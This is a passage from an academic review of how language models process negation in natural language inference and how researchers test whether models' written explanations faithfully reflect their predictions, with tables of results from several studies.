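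$$(1, 0, 1) + uu^{\top}\left[(-1, 0, -1) - (1, 0, 1)\right] = (0, -1, 1).$$

The output changes from 1 to 1 − 2 = −1, as it would if this direction stored the comparison. But the swap did not change $c$. It used the information in $a$ to change $b$, which is always 0 in normal operation.

Many controls would not detect this problem. Swapping in the value from another pair that agrees leaves the output unchanged, as it should, and filling the direction with values from random pairs damages the answers. Checking whether the altered vector resembles those the model normally produces would reveal the problem, because $b$ would have a value it never takes on real input.

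Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this notion of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both papers. The objection is reasonable, since a model may well spread a variable over many directions and ignore some of them later. A subspace that includes ignored directions may therefore be correct, but a successful swap alone can't show that it is. Doan and colleagues don't claim to have found a unique internal variable.

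### Negation outside inference

Two other studies from 2026 looked inside models as they complete a sentence or answer a question containing "not". *How Language Models Process Negation*, from May, uses prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Six models with about 7 billion parameters each preferred the right answer on 92% to 97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Yet adding "not" moved their preference in the right direction more than 95% of the time.

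The researchers attribute many of the errors to attention in later layers, which promotes familiar associations such as "frog" after "amphibian". To test this, they stopped the last token from drawing on the rest of the prompt from a chosen layer onwards. With the best layer for each model, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% for Llama 3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% for Mistral. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so shortcuts in later layers explain only some of the failures.

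The researchers also asked how the models produce a right answer. A model could suppress words related to the negated concept, Y, or it could construct a representation of "not Y" that promotes other words. For "not gas", the output of a middle attention layer promoted the word "solid". At least one middle layer promoted words related to "not Y" in more than 80% of prompts, and at least one suppressed words related to Y in more than 30%. They concluded that the models use both mechanisms and that construction matters more.

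That comparison is less even than it looks, because many more words count as related to "not in Asia" than to "in Asia". Also, one related word among the ten most promoted in any of nine layers was enough to count, and another language model judged whether words were related. Blocking attention in the middle layers sharply lowered accuracy on negated prompts, which is better evidence that those layers matter.

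*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Each model was tested only on questions it had answered correctly without the negation. The models repeated their original answer in 37.4% to 71.1% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 39.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52.0%. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it originally.

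Yoon and colleagues found several changes that happen together inside four of the open models. Some attention heads attend less to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Others attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. Certain neurons then promote an alternative, such as "Paris". These neurons tend to promote similar alternatives whatever answer the model has to avoid, and models are especially likely to fail when the answer to avoid is the one these neurons usually promote.

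Yoon and colleagues argue that failures occur because the correction is too weak. In one attention head of Gemma 3 12B, negation cut the share of attention on words like "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated its answer. They also strengthened the correction in cases where the model had always repeated its answer. Suppressing retrieval further, by removing what the selected heads still took from those words, lowered repetition only to 94.9%. Doubling the effect of negation on the selected neurons, which promotes an alternative more strongly, lowered it to 58.6%.

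The two studies differ more in emphasis than in their findings. Both find suppression and promotion, and the promoted "solid" and "Paris" may come from similar processes. The main difference is that one attributes models' failures to competing shortcuts in later layers, and the other to a correction that is too weak. Both explanations can be true, because a correction is too weak only relative to whatever supports the original answer, and the shortcuts could be part of that support.

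Neither study contradicts Doan and colleagues, whose task is different. To judge "John visited PlaceA" against "John did not visit PlaceA," a model needs to compare two given sentences, not name somewhere else that John might have gone. It could do so without representing "not PlaceA" or suppressing an answer from memory. The same model might use both kinds of process, depending on the task. Gemma 3 12B would be a good model to test this on, because it passed Doan and colleagues' initial tests and is the main model in Yoon and colleagues' internal analysis.

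## Explanations that models write in words

For the premise "John did not visit the museum" and the hypothesis "John visited the museum," a method that highlights words can mark "not" and "visited". A person or a model writing an explanation can add that "not" denies the visit the hypothesis reports, so the two sentences can't both be true. In an example from Camburu and colleagues, a method marks "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors", but readers can't tell whether the model learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman, or whether it paired "mountain" with "outdoors".

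A model can write a correct reason that did not affect its prediction. Researchers have tried to prevent this by making the model write its explanation before its prediction, and they have designed tests to detect it.

### Explaining before or after the answer

Camburu and colleagues trained recurrent networks on e-SNLI using two designs. In the first, a network predicts a label and then writes a reason for it. In the second, one network writes a reason from the two sentences, and another predicts the label from that reason alone. The researchers graded the reasons for the first 100 test pairs. For the first design, they counted only the pairs that the network had labeled correctly.

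| Design | Label accuracy | Correct reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.0% | – |
| Label, then reason | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Reason, then label | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Reason, then label, with attention | 81.7% | 64.3% |

Camburu and colleagues selected the label-first network for its label accuracy and the explanation-first networks for how well they predicted the wording of human reasons, so the networks differ in more than the order of label and explanation. The researchers accept the explanation-first networks' slightly lower accuracy because explaining first gives more confidence that a correct label has the right reasons behind it.

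They also trained a network to write reasons from the hypothesis alone. Only about 7 of its first 100 reasons were correct, although a similar network got 66 of the 100 labels right. A shortcut that gives the label therefore rarely gives a correct reason. But a model that sees both sentences could take its label from the shortcut and its reason from the premise.

Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, argue that even explaining first can amount to explaining afterwards. People phrase their reasons differently for each label, so a network that imitates them has to settle on a label before it can write. The second network then only needs to recognise the phrasing. Their own system works as follows:

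1. Three language models each write a reason for one label, whether or not that label is right.
2. A classifier reads the sentence pair with each reason and scores how well they fit.
3. The label whose reason scores highest becomes the prediction.

This classifier could also use a reason only to identify which label it supports, then predict from the sentences alone whether that label is right. To discourage this, Kumar and Talukdar added training examples in which the correct reason had to outscore reasons for the same label taken from other pairs. They then tested the system by giving each pair such borrowed reasons.

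| System | Label accuracy | Correct reasons for 100 pairs | Accuracy with own reasons, with borrowed reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, then reason | 91.5% | 81.4 | – |
| Reason, then label | 86.2% | 71.2 | – |
| NILE without the extra training | 90.9% | 80.8 | 91.6%, 88.1% |
| NILE | 90.7% | 82.4 | 91.3%, 35.3% |

Without the extra training, NILE's predictions hardly depended on having the right explanations. When the classifier's input was only the explanations and not the sentences, its accuracy was 69.4% without the extra training and 46.1% with it. A sufficiency test would therefore have hidden the problem by making the version without the extra training look more faithful.

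With the extra training, NILE's accuracy fell to about chance when the reasons came from other pairs. But the training rewarded this behaviour, and a borrowed reason is easy to detect if it mentions a dog and the sentences are about a museum. The classifier might not detect a reason that mentions the museum but is wrong about what "not" applies to.

### Wording that gives away the label

Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from the human-written explanation alone, and it was right 96.8% of the time. Much of this accuracy is legitimate, since a good explanation indicates the answer. For example, "A man is not a woman" suggests a contradiction. But stock phrases also reveal the label. Anyone could fill in "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" without understanding either sentence, and a reader would still know that the label was neutral.

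This causes trouble for a common way of judging explanations, which is to ask whether they help an observer predict the model's answer. An explanation that gives the answer away always helps. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, correct for this with a second language model as the observer. It predicts the first model's answer $\hat y$ from the sentence pair $x$, from the explanation $e$, and from both. An explanation leaks if the observer gets the answer right from $e$ alone. For the leaking and non-leaking explanations separately, they compute

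$$\mathrm{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in k}\left(\mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i, e_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i \mid x_i]\right),$$

where $k$ is one of the two groups, $n_k$ is its size, and each $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the observer is right and 0 if not. The final score, LAS, is the average of the two groups' scores.

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. These 90 raise the observer's correct answers from 72 to 90, a gain of 20 percentage points. The other ten lower the observer's correct answers from 8 to 7, a loss of 10 points. Overall accuracy rises by 17 points, but LAS is only (20 − 10)/2 = 5.

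The next table gives results on SNLI, with 95% confidence intervals. For human explanations, the observer predicts the human label.

| Source of explanations | Observer's accuracy | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4% | 4.3 ± 2.0 |
| One model writes a reason, another answers | 93.9% | 0.6 ± 0.9 |
| One model does both, reason written without the answer | 93.7% | −15.8 ± 1.8 |
| One model does both, reason written for its answer | 99.97% | 4.3 ± 4.1 |
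| A reason for every label, another model chooses | 99.8% | 6.7 ± 4.5 |

Models that wrote reasons for a given label reached about the same LAS as people. The −15.8 comes from explanations that didn't leak and tended to mislead the observer. About 97% of the human explanations leaked, so the remaining 3% determine half of the human score.

A high LAS still doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful. If a classifier answers "contradiction" because of the word "sleeping", the explanation that a man inspecting a uniform must be awake could help an observer predict that answer, even though it isn't the classifier's reason. Human ratings don't establish faithfulness either. Crowd workers gave SNLI explanations an average of 3.21 out of 5 when they leaked the answer and 3.02 when they didn't, and leakage predicted ratings better than any other factor measured.

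Leakage may also explain some large gains in accuracy. In *Explanations explained*, Zaninello, Dessì and colleagues (2025) gave e-SNLI explanations to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 50% without explanations, 61% with human ones and 95% with those written by a small DeepSeek model. They anonymised the explanations to avoid simply suggesting the answer, but the DeepSeek model had seen the correct label, and its phrasing could still reveal the label. Even when the DeepSeek model was asked to describe when the label might *not* hold, its explanations raised accuracy to 60%.

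### Inserting a word and looking for it

In the counterfactual test from *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) insert a word or short phrase into a sentence pair. If the model's prediction changes, its new explanation should mention the inserted text.

In one pair, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model correctly answered "neutral". When the hypothesis became "A tall person in a blue suit," the model changed its answer to "contradiction", which is correct because the suit is black. But its new explanation was "A man is not a tall person." This explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention "blue".

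They inserted words into the inputs of four systems built on T5, a language model from Google. Some systems wrote an explanation for a given label, and others wrote one without being given a label. Some used a single model to predict the label and write the explanation, and others used a separate model for each task. Some insertions were random adjectives and adverbs, and a model trained to make such edits wrote the rest. For 61% to 67% of the e-SNLI test pairs, at least one insertion changed the prediction. In 49% to 58% of those cases, they found an explanation that left out the inserted words, so the test revealed a failure on 31% to 37% of all pairs. No design was consistently the most faithful.

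These percentages depend on how many insertions the researchers try. They tried only a few positions and a few candidates for each position, and trying more would probably uncover more failures. An explanation that fails can still give a real reason for the prediction, because a prediction may have several causes. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an insertion might make the model rely more on another part of the sentences. They still think the explanation should mention the insertion, since adding it changed the answer.

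The opposite problem is more serious. A model that copied both sentences in full as its explanation would mention every inserted word and pass every time.

### Measuring how far the prediction moves

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, raise this objection and a second one. The original test counts only changes of label. An insertion that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% can count as important, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not. They therefore measure the whole shift,

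$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y \left|p_y - q_y\right|,$$

where $p_y$ and $q_y$ are the probabilities of label $y$ before and after the insertion. The two insertions in the example would have shifts of at least 0.02 and 0.48. The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between $D$ and whether the explanation mentions the word. To score well, a model has to mention words that matter and leave out words that don't, so copying the input no longer works.

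In one pair, the premise mentions four horses and the hypothesis is that they are scrawny. Adding "joyous" before "horses" shifted the prediction by 0.7, and the model explained that the horses "are joyous, so they are not scrawny." The argument is poor because a joyous horse can be thin, but it may well faithfully describe what changed the model's answer.

Siegel and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2, each with 20 solved e-SNLI examples in the prompt. In each cell, the first figure is how often the explanation left out a word that had changed the label, and the second is the correlation.

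| Model | Answer first | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 32.5%, 0.25 | 43.5%, 0.14 |
| 13B | 39.4%, 0.23 | 45.5%, 0.19 |
| 70B | 29.3%, 0.41 | 37.2%, 0.30 |

The largest model gave the most faithful explanations, whether it explained before or after answering. At every model size, explanations were less faithful when they came before the answer, contrary to the hope that this order would make them more trustworthy. Explaining first also lowered accuracy, from 85.5% to 74.9% for the largest model, so the difference in faithfulness may not come from the order alone.

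On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, the correlation showed a weakness that the omission rate did not. Explanations left out the decisive word in only 24% to 32% of cases, a lower rate than on e-SNLI, but the correlations were below 0.09 because the explanations repeated much of the question, whether or not it mattered.

A positive correlation could also come from imitation. People explaining an SNLI label tend to mention the words that matter to it, and a model that imitates them will do the same. If those words also tend to move the model's predictions, mentions will correlate with shifts even if the model produces its answers and explanations by separate processes. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) makes the broader objection that many such tests only check whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. Sun cites a 2025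 follow-up by Siegel and colleagues that adapts the test to closed models whose answer probabilities researchers can't see. The adapted test is open to the same objection because it also relies on outputs.

### Choosing explanations by their faithfulness scores

If faithfulness scores measure something useful, explanations with high scores might make better examples in a prompt. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (August 2026), Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o mini, two Llama models and a Mistral model. Each prompt contained six solved examples with explanations, chosen at random or by one of two scores.

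One score averages three checks, such as whether the model detects that information is missing when key words are removed. The other uses a single check, in which the model edits its explanation to support a different label, then answers the question again with the edited explanation in its input. If it switches to that label, the original explanation counts as faithful.

The table gives average accuracy on e-SNLI. For the second row, the researchers used the same sentence pairs as in the first but replaced the model's explanations with human ones.

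| Explanations | Random | Three checks: highest, lowest | Single check: highest, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | 71.1% | 71.3%, 73.5% | 71.6%, 67.5% |
| Human | 72.6% | 76.2%, 75.6% | 74.1%, 76.3% |

Accuracy was 72.4% with random examples and no explanations. Adding human explanations improved it by almost nothing, and adding the models' own lowered it slightly. Choosing the explanations that scored least faithful on the three checks worked better than choosing the most faithful. Human explanations did about as well on the pairs where the model's own had scored lowest, which suggests that the choice of pairs mattered more than faithfulness.

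The content of the explanations did affect accuracy. In the set chosen by the three checks, accuracy with human explanations fell by 10.6 points when the researchers shuffled them among the examples.

Across the study's six datasets, the two scores disagreed in roughly half of cases about whether an explanation was faithful. Two unrelated scores would disagree as often if one of them rated half of the explanations faithful. The single check is also open to the leakage problem, since the model may switch labels simply because the edited explanation gives away the new one. The model had originally got every example wrong, and the researchers had it write a new explanation for the correct label, so the text no longer explained the model's original answer.

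### Explanations in another language

Companies often want explanations in English even when their users write in other languages. In *Lost in Interpretation* (May 2026), Banerjee, Jha and colleagues tested how this affects the evidence a model cites. They translated e-SNLI into four languages and had two models predict a label, copy the decisive words from the input, and write an explanation either in the input's language or in English.

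They mask the copied words and count how often the prediction changes (comprehensiveness), then keep only those words and count how often it stays the same (sufficiency). Higher is better for both here, whereas in DeYoung and colleagues' version low sufficiency is better. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with the input's language first and English second:

| Input | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with people |
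|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.58, 0.51 | 0.34, 0.41 | 0.60, 0.52 |
| Hindi | 0.72, 0.46 | 0.25, 0.39 | 0.42, 0.47 |
| Arabic | 0.66, 0.48 | 0.28, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.54 |
| Bengali | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.40, 0.45 | 0.38, 0.51 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, comprehensiveness also fell and sufficiency rose in all four languages. Both models' label accuracy changed by less than one point. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that explanations in English cite words that would justify the label but the model depended on less.

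In a Hindi example, the premise is that a woman took an umbrella because it was raining, and the hypothesis is that she used one because of the rain. Qwen's Hindi explanation cited both the rain and the umbrella, and masking them changed its answer to "neutral". Its English explanation cited only the rain, and masking that didn't change the answer. But masking fewer words is less likely to change an answer, and the scores don't correct for how many words the model cites. The scores also cover only the cited words, so the study doesn't test whether the English sentences describe the model correctly.

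### Guiding explanations with highlights

If highlights are more faithful than written reasons, they could help a model decide what to write about. Sun's doctoral thesis, submitted in July 2026, includes a method of this kind, which Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, introduced:

1. Train a model to predict labels only.
2. Use its attention weights to find the most important words, word pairs or phrase pairs.
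3. Treat the words as points in a network and link those that the highlights connect.
4. Add a layer that passes information along these links, and train the enlarged model to write both a label and an explanation.

The method improved faithfulness by up to 12.18% across e-SNLI and two other datasets. Word pairs and phrase pairs helped more than single words on tasks that involve relating different parts of the input, such as NLI.

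However, the highlights come from the model in step 1, and the enlarged model may rely on different words after its own training. Yuan and colleagues also measured the improvement with the counterfactual test, which checks for important words. A method that steers explanations towards such words should do well on this test, regardless of how the explanations describe them. Like the phrase links that Ray Choudhury and colleagues drew from attention, these links don't show whether two phrases agree or conflict.

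Sun's thesis also describes a fact-checking method that uses phrase pairs to make a model write about agreements and conflicts in the evidence. This is closer to what negation requires, but the method is meant to explain the model's uncertainty.

### Whether the explanation gets "not" right

None of these tests directly checks whether an explanation gives a negation its correct role. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that an illogical explanation would pass their test if it mentioned the right words. They also inserted only single adjectives and adverbs at random, so few if any of the insertions can have been negations.

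Suppose a researcher negates the premise "John visited the museum," and the model's answer changes from entailment to contradiction. The researcher then tests the model's explanation by searching it for the word "not." The explanation "If John did not visit the museum, he may have gone to the library" passes, although it gives no reason for a contradiction. The explanation "John stayed away from the museum, so the hypothesis is false" gives the reason but fails.

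The word "not" also appears in stock phrases such as "does not mean", even in explanations that are not about a negation in the sentences. Siegel and colleagues search for strings of letters, so even "another" would count as a mention of "not".

A second test by Atanasova and colleagues takes explanations that follow a template, such as "X is the same as Y," and gives the model X and Y as a new premise and hypothesis. If the explanation states the model's real reason, the model should give the new pair the same label. For one neutral pair, the explanation was "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." Given "People are talking" and "They are having a chat," the model answered "entailment", so the explanation failed the test.

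The test applied to only 39% to 45% of the e-SNLI pairs because it requires both X and Y to be sentences. Between 17% and 24% of the explanations for those pairs failed the test.

This test can catch some mistakes about negation. Suppose both original sentences are "John did not visit the museum," and the explanation is that "John visited the museum" is the same as "John did not visit the museum." The explanation would pass a search for "not," but the new pair is a contradiction, so a model that compares polarities would expose the error. If the explanation dropped "not" from both sentences, the new pair would still be an entailment, and the test would miss the mistake.

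A more direct test would use the explanation to predict the model's answer to a changed pair. Suppose the premise is "John visited the museum," the hypothesis is "John did not visit the museum," and the model answers "contradiction". One explanation is that "not" denies the visit in the premise. Another is that hypotheses with "not" are usually contradictions. Both mention "not", but they lead to different predictions if the researcher negates the premise too. Under the first explanation, the answer should become "entailment", and under the second it should stay "contradiction". Running the model on the new pair would show which prediction is right. If the model relies on the shortcut, the second prediction would be right, even though the second explanation is a worse argument for the original answer.
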